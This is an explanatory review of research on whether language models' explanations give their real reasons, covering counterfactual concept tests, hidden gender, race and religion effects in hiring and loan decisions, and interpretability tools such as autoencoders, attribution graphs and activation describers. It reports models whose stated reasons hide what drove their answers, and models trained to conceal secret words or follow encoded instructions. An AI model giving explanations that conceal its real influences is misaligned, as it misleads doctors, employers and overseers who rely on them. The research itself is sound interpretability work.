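Some of Claude's explanations for its answers to medical questions could mislead a doctor. One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with anorexia who has collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never cited her being alert and oriented, which had the largest effect, 0.32. Without that detail, Claude's preferred answer changed from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. Using her mental state this way may be medically sound, but a doctor who read the explanations would think it had played no part in the answer.

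A score can also be high when the explanations leave out an influential concept. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question because its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had the largest effect, 0.37. But the men's wealth had an effect of 0.28, and the explanations cited it only 2% of the time. The score is a correlation, so it doesn't show how large the effects are. In a question about which of two office workers is productive, no concept had an effect above 0.03 on Claude's answers, yet Claude scored 0.82. Reading the effects and citation rates themselves makes more sense than relying on the score.

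### Newer models

These models all date from 2024 or earlier. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which now have successors. The researchers consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

In their experiment, a model reads a short profile, decides, for example, whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. Five other language models then predict its decision about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. For most tasks, the similar case is a real entry from the same dataset that differs in one or two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

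$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

All 18 models gave explanations that helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. The average score across models was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, which fits the earlier finding that explanations are less faithful when a question touches on ethics. Scores fall short of 100% partly because models answer inconsistently. Perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's usual answers would have given a score of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

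This result is more favourable than that of Matton and colleagues, but an explanation can improve predictions without giving the model's real reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family (Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer. The score fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. About nine-tenths of the benefit was therefore available from a model that had no access to how the original reached its decision. Part of the benefit may come from explanations making the observer think again. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations made observers less inclined to assume that a model would repeat its first answer.

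The small remaining advantage bears on a dispute about whether models can introspect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that models have some self-knowledge. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on a model drawing on reasoning it wrote before answering, since the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning, also had an advantage, of 1.7 points. This counts against the claim that models know nothing about their own decisions, though an advantage this small doesn't justify relying on any particular explanation.

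Some explanations misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest model tested. In one traffic dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. As in the nursing example, gender changed the decision, but the explanation gave another reason.

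### Searching for reasons that a model leaves out

A researcher who tests only suspected influences, such as gender or race, will miss any others. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. A language model reads a few dozen inputs and proposes concepts that might affect the tested model's decision. For each concept, it writes two versions of many inputs, one that makes the concept prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The researchers count how often the decision flips in each direction between the two versions. They report a concept as an unstated influence if the decision flips more in one direction than chance would explain and the tested model cites the concept in at most 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

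They tested seven models, mostly from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favoured women and five favoured Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and they usually did not cite gender or race. The search also found influences that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500 pairs of applications. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair that differed only in a sentence about religion, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the application it rejected, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the one it approved.

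The hidden effects are much smaller than the 44-point swing in the nursing example, but this doesn't show that newer models are less biased. The nursing question was designed to have no right answer, while a résumé contains a lot of other information. Some of the effects may also be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval included zero for a third of those reported across the three tasks.

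The definition of an unstated influence is also lenient. Arcuschin and colleagues count an explanation that calls gender "not a factor" as citing gender. The definition would therefore miss a model that regularly denied using gender while using it, although its explanations would be worse than ones that didn't mention gender. Matton and colleagues would count the same denials as a failure to cite gender.

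Researchers have also begun to train models on this kind of test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for mentioning a factor if and only if inserting that factor changes the model's decision. This training encourages the model to cite influences that the insertion test can detect, so a fair evaluation would need different kinds of influences from those used in training.

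### When a concept cannot change alone

All of these tests assume that a researcher can change one concept and leave the rest of the text as it was, which isn't always possible. The clearest failure is in the anorexia question. Deleting the statement that the patient is anorexic had an effect of at most 0.04 on any of the three models, even though the question is about treating her anorexia. The text still says that she refuses meals and calls herself fat, so a model can easily infer the diagnosis. The explanations were scored as unfaithful because they always cited her anorexia, but the fault more likely lies in the test.

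Matton and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which mainly affects deletions. If a concept's value is replaced rather than deleted, such as when a question gives a different race, the model can use the new value and has less need to infer the old one from a name. They propose changing related concepts together. Some concepts overlap too much to separate. For example, a patient's reason for a visit may be her symptoms.

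Edits can also go wrong. Matton and colleagues checked 50 counterfactuals from each task and found errors in 6% of the social-bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. In the question about buying drugs, GPT-4o was supposed to change only the two people's races but changed their genders too.

Even an edit that correctly changes a concept may change something else too. Arcuschin and colleagues tested gender in several ways, including changing pronouns, writing "male Director" and turning "Neil" into "Neila". "Neila" is a rarer name than "Neil", and few people describe themselves as a male director, so a model could be reacting to the unusual wording as well as to gender. The researchers had another language model reject concepts whose edits changed too much else, but it missed some problems, such as an edit that made Miguel Garcia, a loan applicant with a Hispanic name, a Hindu.

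Mayne and colleagues criticise single-concept edits for a different reason. A model may react to a combination, such as old age together with high cholesterol, and changing one concept at a time can miss this. When they applied the method of Matton and colleagues to breast-cancer records, it produced patients who made no medical sense. Their own comparisons avoid this by using real records, but they are less precise, because when two features differ at once, one can't tell from a correct prediction which of them the model used.

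### Explanations computed from outside

Many concept explanations for language models come from a separate method that estimates how much each concept matters, not from the model itself. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues created CEBaB, a benchmark for checking such estimates against the true effects. It consists of short restaurant reviews and versions that people edited to change one concept, such as the quality of the food. The change in a model's output between a review and its edited version serves as the true effect.

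Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate what would have happened if the concept had been different. Their benchmark starts from rules that they wrote themselves, so they know exactly how each concept depends on the others. One of the three datasets contains interviews with nurses, which a model uses to predict workplace violence. Age and years of experience each have three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and the rule for experience is

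$$\text{experience} = 0.8 \times \text{age} + \text{noise}, \text{ rounded to 0, 1 or 2}$$

Suppose a nurse is in the youngest group (0) and her noise is 0.3. Her experience is 0.3, which rounds to 0 and stands for 4–9 years. To create the counterfactual, the researchers move her to the oldest group (2) and keep the noise at 0.3. Her experience is now 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9, which rounds to 2 and stands for 20–25 years. The rules for her type of licence and her seniority also use these values.

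GPT-4o then writes an interview from each set of values, using the same template and background details about the nurse. It always picks the most likely next word, so the difference between the two texts isn't due to chance. In the other datasets, a model diagnoses an illness from a forum post or rates a job applicant from a personal statement.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models: three small ones trained for each task, plus Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, all of them from 2024 or earlier. The methods belong to four families:

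- **Edited texts.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrites the text with the new value, and the change in the explained model's output is the estimated effect.
- **Matching.** The method searches a collection of texts for the three most similar ones that already have the new value, and compares the model's outputs for those with its output for the original. The five versions define similarity differently.
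- **Concept erasure.** This removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to read the concept, then measures how the output changes.
- **Concept attribution.** ConceptSHAP uses TCAV's concept directions and divides the credit for the model's performance among them.

The main measure checks whether a method orders the effects correctly. Suppose a model rates applicants as weak, good or outstanding. A better education changes the three probabilities by −0.30, +0.10 and +0.20, and a different age changes them by −0.05, 0 and +0.05. Subtracting the age effects from the education effects gives −0.25, +0.10 and +0.15. If the method's estimates give differences of −0.05, −0.05 and +0.10, two of the three signs match, so the score is 0.67.

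A perfect method would score 1, and guessing the signs at random would score about 0.5. A method can score below 0.5 if it often gives two changes exactly the same effect, because a tie matches neither sign.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Matching, with a model trained for the task | 0.74 |
| Matching, by predicted concepts (two versions) | 0.69 |
| Matching, by general text similarity (two versions) | 0.64–0.65 |
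| Edited texts | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (forum posts only) | 0.46 |

ConceptSHAP isn't in the table because it ranks concepts for a whole dataset, not for single texts. Its average scores at this ranking were between 0.33 and 0.45, the lowest of any method on every dataset. But it ranks concepts by how much they contribute to the model's performance, and that order can differ from the order of their effects on the model's output.

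The 0.74 is probably too optimistic for large language models. The best method judges similarity with a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, that the researchers trained for the task, and it works best when the model it explains is closely related to that one. It scored 0.88 when the explained model was also a trained DeBERTa. For GPT-4o it scored 0.70, barely better than the 0.67 from matching by general text similarity.

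Errors in the order can hide an important concept. When GPT-4o rated job applicants, the three concepts with the largest overall effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, work experience and age, while using edited texts gave education, work experience and socioeconomic background. An employer relying on either list would not have learned that race was among the top three.

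Toker and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reacted less to demographic concepts than the trained models did, probably because of safety training. Their figures only partly support this. Of the five models, GPT-4o reacted least to gender in the job applications but most to race in the nurse interviews.

### Why edited texts did well before

Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that edited texts gave the best explanations on the CEBaB benchmark. Toker and colleagues argue that this success came from the benchmark's design. CEBaB based its true effects on human edits of short, simple reviews, and a language model asked to change one concept makes much the same edits as a person. A high score therefore showed that the model edited like a person, but not that it had estimated what would have happened if the concept had been different.

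In the new benchmark, the counterfactual nurse is both older and more experienced. An editor that changes only her age will miss part of the effect. Tests with different instructions support this account. On the job applications, edits scored 0.49 when the prompt told Gemini to change one concept and nothing else. The best score was 0.58, from a prompt that listed all the concepts and allowed linked ones to change, at least according to the wording that Toker and colleagues print. (Elsewhere they describe this prompt as holding the other concepts fixed, and for the main experiments they chose another one, which scored 0.54.)

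The comparison also favours matching. GPT-4o wrote the collection of texts using the same rules and the same kind of templates as the test texts, so it was easy to find similar texts with the right combination of concepts. Gemini had no access to that collection. With real job applications, nobody would know the rules, and a close match might not exist.

The two studies measure different effects, so the low score for edited texts also doesn't undermine the tests of Matton and colleagues. Toker and colleagues measure the total effect of a concept, including changes in everything that depends on it, while Matton and colleagues hold the other concepts fixed and measure the direct effect. An employer who wants to know whether a model would treat the same résumé differently under a woman's name needs the direct effect, and a careful edit is a good way to measure it. The total effect is more relevant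 to how the model treats women whose education and experience also differ from men's. The explanation "gender mattered" could refer to either effect.

### The route inside the model

Changing the input shows whether a concept matters to the answer, but not how the model uses it. For example, the approval rate for the loan applicants rose by 3.7 points with a sentence about religion. The model might favour applicants for belonging to a minority, or it might treat religious practice as a sign of a stable life. Either would produce the same rise, but a bank that wanted to correct the model would need to know which it was.

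An effect of zero is also ambiguous. If either of two concepts is enough for a decision, as with the bird's yellow belly and black crown, changing only one leaves the decision the same. Each concept then has an effect of zero, even if the model used both and its explanation correctly cited them. Changing both together would show that they matter as a pair, but only evidence from inside the model could show whether it used both or stopped at the first.

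## Do features found inside language models give better reasons?

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of its layers contain neurons, each of which computes one number, called an activation, for each token. Researchers have to examine these activations to find out how the model gets from a question to its answer. If each neuron stood for one concept, an explanation could list the active neurons.

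Most neurons don't match concepts this neatly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron performs several seemingly unrelated functions. They think this is partly due to superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so not every concept can have its own neuron.

### From activations to features

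A layer with only two activations can still represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction:

- "legal text" is (1, 0)
- "French" is (−0.5, 0.87)
- "rabbits" is (−0.5, −0.87)

The first activation changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them, so neither has a clear meaning. But activations of (−1, 1.74) are exactly two units of "French".

A sparse autoencoder searches for such directions when nobody knows them in advance. Its encoder turns the activations $a$ into amounts $f_i$ of a large number of features. Its decoder multiplies each amount by that feature's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. A typical training objective is to minimise

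$$\left\lVert a - \sum_i f_i d_i \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty on the total amount of all features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty matters because many combinations can produce the same activations. One unit of "legal text", three of "French" and one of "rabbits" also add up to (−1, 1.74). Both combinations have zero error, but the penalty is 5λ for the three features together and 2λ for "French" alone, so training favours "French" alone. Some autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit, such as 32 active features at a time.

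This method came closest to reproducing an image classifier's decisions in Kumar and Ahuja's tests, but it has the same limit as concept directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if a network had only processed red triangles, an autoencoder, like TCAV, would struggle to separate "red" from "triangle".

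### How features get their labels

Training produces often tens of thousands of features, which have numbers but no names. Researchers usually have a language model write the labels. It reads passages in which a feature is most active and describes what they have in common.

One example in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) is a feature that was most active on the word "Development" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority". Its label included economic concepts, business, growth and improvement, which is much broader than those passages justify.

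Fuzzing is a common way to score a label. A language model receives the label and some passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. On the usual scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. This is a test of right label, because it checks whether the label predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't involve the explained model's answers, so it can't show real use.

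### Tracing the steps to an answer

Lindsey and colleagues went further and traced how features affect one another. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from one prompt to one answer:

1. The researchers train a replacement model, in which features take over the work of the neurons. It contains 30 million features across all layers.
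2. For the chosen prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference between the replacement model's activations and the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. These contributions are the links in the graph.
4. They remove the features and links that contribute little, then group features with related meanings by hand.

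Nobody can interpret the error terms, but they show how much the labelled features leave unexplained. If those features contributed 6 units to an answer and the error terms 2, a quarter of the total would have no explanation.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also had a direct link to "Austin". The graph therefore shows the model using both a two-step route and a shortcut, which would be hard to discover by changing the question.

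A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it there. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then asked the same question about Oakland to find features for "California". When they replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with these, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

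This is better evidence than a derivative or a label score. The change in the answer shows that the model uses the features. The new answer, the capital of California, supports the labels, which the researchers had settled on before they measured the effects.

They got similar results with poetry. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break between the two lines. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

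Some of these interventions were far from normal conditions. The model gave a synonym instead of an antonym only after the researchers added the synonym features at about four times their usual strength. They also caution that their technique guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

The same model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. In the graph, one group of features estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". Another group computed only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these results gave 95.

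When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same kinds of features as before and no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

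Tests that change the question could not easily have exposed the difference between the method the model stated and the one it used, because both give the same sum for any two numbers. The model's answer to a counterfactual such as 36 + 58 would fit either method. The stated method also works, so someone who learned it from the model could add correctly without knowing how the model does it.

The evidence for the last-digit feature's label is unusually strong because the feature was active in texts that nobody had chosen as addition problems. One was a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

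### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the poetry study, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The model may not always plan ahead, or the replacement model may lack the right features.

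Part of the gap exists because the method copies the attention patterns and so can't show what produced them. In the antonym example, the "antonym" features seemed to act mainly by changing those patterns, so the graph missed one of the most important links.

Simplification also makes the labels somewhat less accurate. One of the features grouped under "Texas" is active on text about law and government in Texas. The label "Texas" is close enough for a question about state capitals, but it would be a poor label for a question about courts.

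The graphs are therefore weakest on completeness. Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on them to declare a model safe, because a search that finds no problem could easily have missed one.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested what a high label score proves by applying the procedure to untrained networks. They used open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on activations from the trained model, the same model before training, and versions with weights replaced by random numbers. They then scored the labels of 100 features from each autoencoder.

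In many settings, the scores for trained and untrained networks were similar. Their summary curves overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was larger for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance level.

The control suggests an explanation. Even in an untrained network, the word "papers" starts from the same code each time, so it produces related activations. An autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a label that mentions the word will predict when the feature is active. The label may be right even though the network has learned nothing, so a high label score is not evidence that a network actually uses the feature.

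Heap and colleagues note that autoencoders may still find more in trained models than in random ones. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, and some of these broader features still had accurate labels, whereas features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. An average label score hides this difference. The problem affects the Dallas and addition experiments less, because they tested features by using them to change the model's answers.

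### A different list each time

Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. Each had about 131,000 features and was trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. The runs shared only 30% of their features.

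Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of autoencoder. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on total feature activation were more stable than those with a fixed limit on the number of active features. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a full list of the features that a model "truly" uses.

Two different lists of features could both be accurate. One run might find a single feature for Texas, while another finds separate features for Texan law and Texan cities. Each of these features could have a correct label, and changing any of them could affect an answer. So the result mainly casts doubt on whether any one list is complete. If an auditor finds no feature for gender in one run, another run might still contain one.

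Checking that two autoencoders work equally well doesn't solve this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

### Turning a feature up

If a feature stands for a concept, strengthening it should make the model write about that concept. This intervention, called steering, tests the feature's label and its influence together. A feature labelled "rabbits" fails the test if strengthening it produces text about something else or changes nothing.

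*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for steering. It includes prompts for writing two kinds of reply to an instruction, an ordinary one and one that works in a chosen concept. Its main result, given in the title, is that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Someone who only wants to control what a model writes therefore has a strong reason to use another method.

This is a weaker objection to features as explanations, because the fault may lie in how researchers chose and labelled them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure. The autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, which retrains a model by adjusting a small set of added weights. When Jørgensen and Hansen used only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure, the chosen features still had a surprisingly strong effect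 on the concepts in their labels.

The improvement depended on supervised selection, which gives up some of the autoencoder's advantage of needing no labelled examples. Steering also shows only that a feature can influence the output when someone turns it up. To show that the feature influenced an ordinary answer, a researcher has to remove or replace it while the model produces that answer, as in the Dallas experiment.

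### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which avoids the labelling step. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so the token itself serves as the label. Leaving out a rescaling step, it computes

$$\text{token scores} = W J h$$

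Here $h$ stands for the activations at some layer. $J$ measures how much a small change in each of them changes the final layer's activations, for the current token and later ones. Like TCAV, it uses derivatives, but it averages them over 1,000 prompts. $W$ is the model's last step, which turns final-layer activations into a score for each possible token. A high score for "spider" therefore means that the activations tend to make the model say "spider" at some point, even if it doesn't in this answer.

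For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, so that 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", for example, would become 0.5 and 4. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the test on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement concept at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

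The "ant" direction might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also tried swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer.

Another experiment found a concept that was present in the model but not used for every task. The model read passages in Spanish and other languages, and the researchers replaced its internal concept of the passage's language with another, such as Spanish with French. The model then said the Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens during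 all of these tasks, so its appearance alone did not show that the model was using it.

For some tasks, these swaps are strong evidence that the model uses the representations the lens identifies, but those representations never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations. They matter more than that share implies, because a small part of the activations can have a large effect. According to Anthropic, a model prevented from using them still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". An explanation based on the lens would therefore miss much of how a model recalls simple facts or produces grammatical sentences.

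Apart from some experimental extensions, the lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but Anthropic's researchers ran the main tests on Anthropic's models.

### Training a second model to describe activations

A list of single words can still be hard to interpret, so other researchers train a second language model to describe activations in full sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one model's activations into a second model and ask it questions about them. They trained the second model on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about a model's instructions, classified texts and predicted neighbouring words.

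Researchers checked the describer's answers on models whose secrets they already knew. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The describer identified the word 21% of the time from prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. For models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret tested, a method that used only prompts did better than the describer.

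A describer can also give correct answers without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. Suppose the activations come from a sentence about the United States, and the describer is asked which currency the country uses. It could recover "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, even if the model being described never represented the dollar.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with six kinds of factual question. They compared two describers with the same language model given the original text and no activations. These are the average shares of correct answers:

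| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Describer trained on activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Describer without training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Original text, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations didn't help on average, so these questions can't show whether a describer reports anything beyond the input. In a further test, Li and colleagues gave the describer knowledge that the first model lacked, and the describer often used it to answer. Such a description fails the right-label test even when it is factually correct, because it attributes the describer's knowledge to the first model.

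The secret-word test is more convincing because the text doesn't contain the answer. But the problem remains in ordinary use, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives reconstruction of the surrounding text as one reason these describers are hard to evaluate.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add a check in the other direction. One model describes the activations in words, and another has to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The measure of success is

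$$1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the rebuilt activations}}{\text{average squared distance of activations from their mean}}$$

A description that carries no information scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Training the describers first on summaries of the input text gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised these to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score measures how completely a description captures the activations, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require a description to relate meaningfully to the activations. In principle, the two models could pass information through odd word choices, much as a bottleneck model can hide information in the decimals of its concept scores. The researchers limit this by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising large departures from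 them.

The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. In the rhyme about the carrot, a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then rebuilt the activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference between them. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something the model used.

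Some details in the descriptions were plainly false. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might claim that the text mentions a particular king when it doesn't. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for themes and repeated claims rather than trusting each detail.

Such errors are easy to catch when the claim is about the text, but harder when it is about something the model never wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to check whether a model represents a conversation as a test of its behaviour. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Accurate descriptions would produce this pattern. But the describer, which began as a copy of the model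 it describes, could also have produced it by recovering enough of the conversation to classify it as a likely test itself.

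## Do concept explanations help people know when to trust a model?

Advocates say that concept explanations help people rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving people a model's answers with and without explanations. Some of these studies tested concept explanations. Others tested heatmaps, highlighted words or lists of rules, so their results apply to concepts only indirectly.

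### More trust and better-placed trust

Suppose a doctor looks at 100 photographs of skin lesions, and a model that is right about 70 of them tells her which are melanoma. For each photograph, she either accepts the model's answer or gives the opposite one. Here are three possible outcomes:

| | No explanations | More trust | Better-placed trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 56 | 62 | 62 |
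| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 68 | 80 | 68 |
| Correct diagnoses (of 100) | 74 | 74 | 86 |

In the "more trust" column, explanations lead the doctor to accept 12 more answers, but half of those are wrong, so she makes no more correct diagnoses than before. In the "better-placed trust" column, she accepts the same number of answers as she did without explanations but makes 12 more correct diagnoses. A study that measures only trust would count the first case as a success and miss the improvement in the second.

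Measuring accuracy is better, but it can mislead too. If the model is right with probability $a$, and the doctor accepts a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{her accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

If explanations make a user 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and the model is right 70% of the time, the user's accuracy rises by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points. The user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers call accepting wrong answers overreliance, and a lot of it can go unnoticed in overall accuracy when the model is usually right.

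### When copying the model looks like good judgement

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in earlier research. Several studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the models in those studies were more accurate than the people they helped. In a test on fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model's help. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so the participants would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

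Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 users judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short argument for an answer to the logic questions, so they were not concept-based.

On all three tasks, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But explanations didn't help significantly more than showing only the model's answer and its confidence. They often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, much as in the "more trust" column. Explaining the alternative answer whenever the model was unsure didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

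### Can people predict what the model will do?

Being able to anticipate a model's mistakes helps people know when to distrust it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can predict a model's output after seeing explanations, an ability known as simulatability. The 1,150 online participants saw heatmaps, not concepts. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the model's answers and the heatmaps, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Leaving out the heatmaps for the new images matters because an explanation can reveal the model's answer without teaching anyone how the model works.

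The score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations. For example, people who had seen one type of heatmap averaged 82.5% over the three rounds, and people who had seen none averaged 61.6%, so that heatmap's score is 1.34.

There were three tasks. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families, which is hard for anyone but a botanist. The third often confused two species of fox. For the animal tasks, the researchers chose images so that the model got about half of them wrong and a participant who just named the animal would do no better than chance.

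Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) then used the same procedure to test the concepts found by ACE and by their own method, CRAFT. They reused the earlier results for heatmaps and for people who were given no explanations.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE concepts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT concepts | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
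| CRAFT concepts and where they appear | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The husky result is the best evidence for concept explanations. By the last round, people who had seen CRAFT's concepts and their locations correctly predicted the model's answers 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. The model was so often wrong that they could only have scored this high by learning to predict its mistakes. Concepts without locations helped only slightly more than the best heatmap, so the advantage seems to come mainly from showing both together. On the leaf images, concepts and heatmaps were about equally useful.

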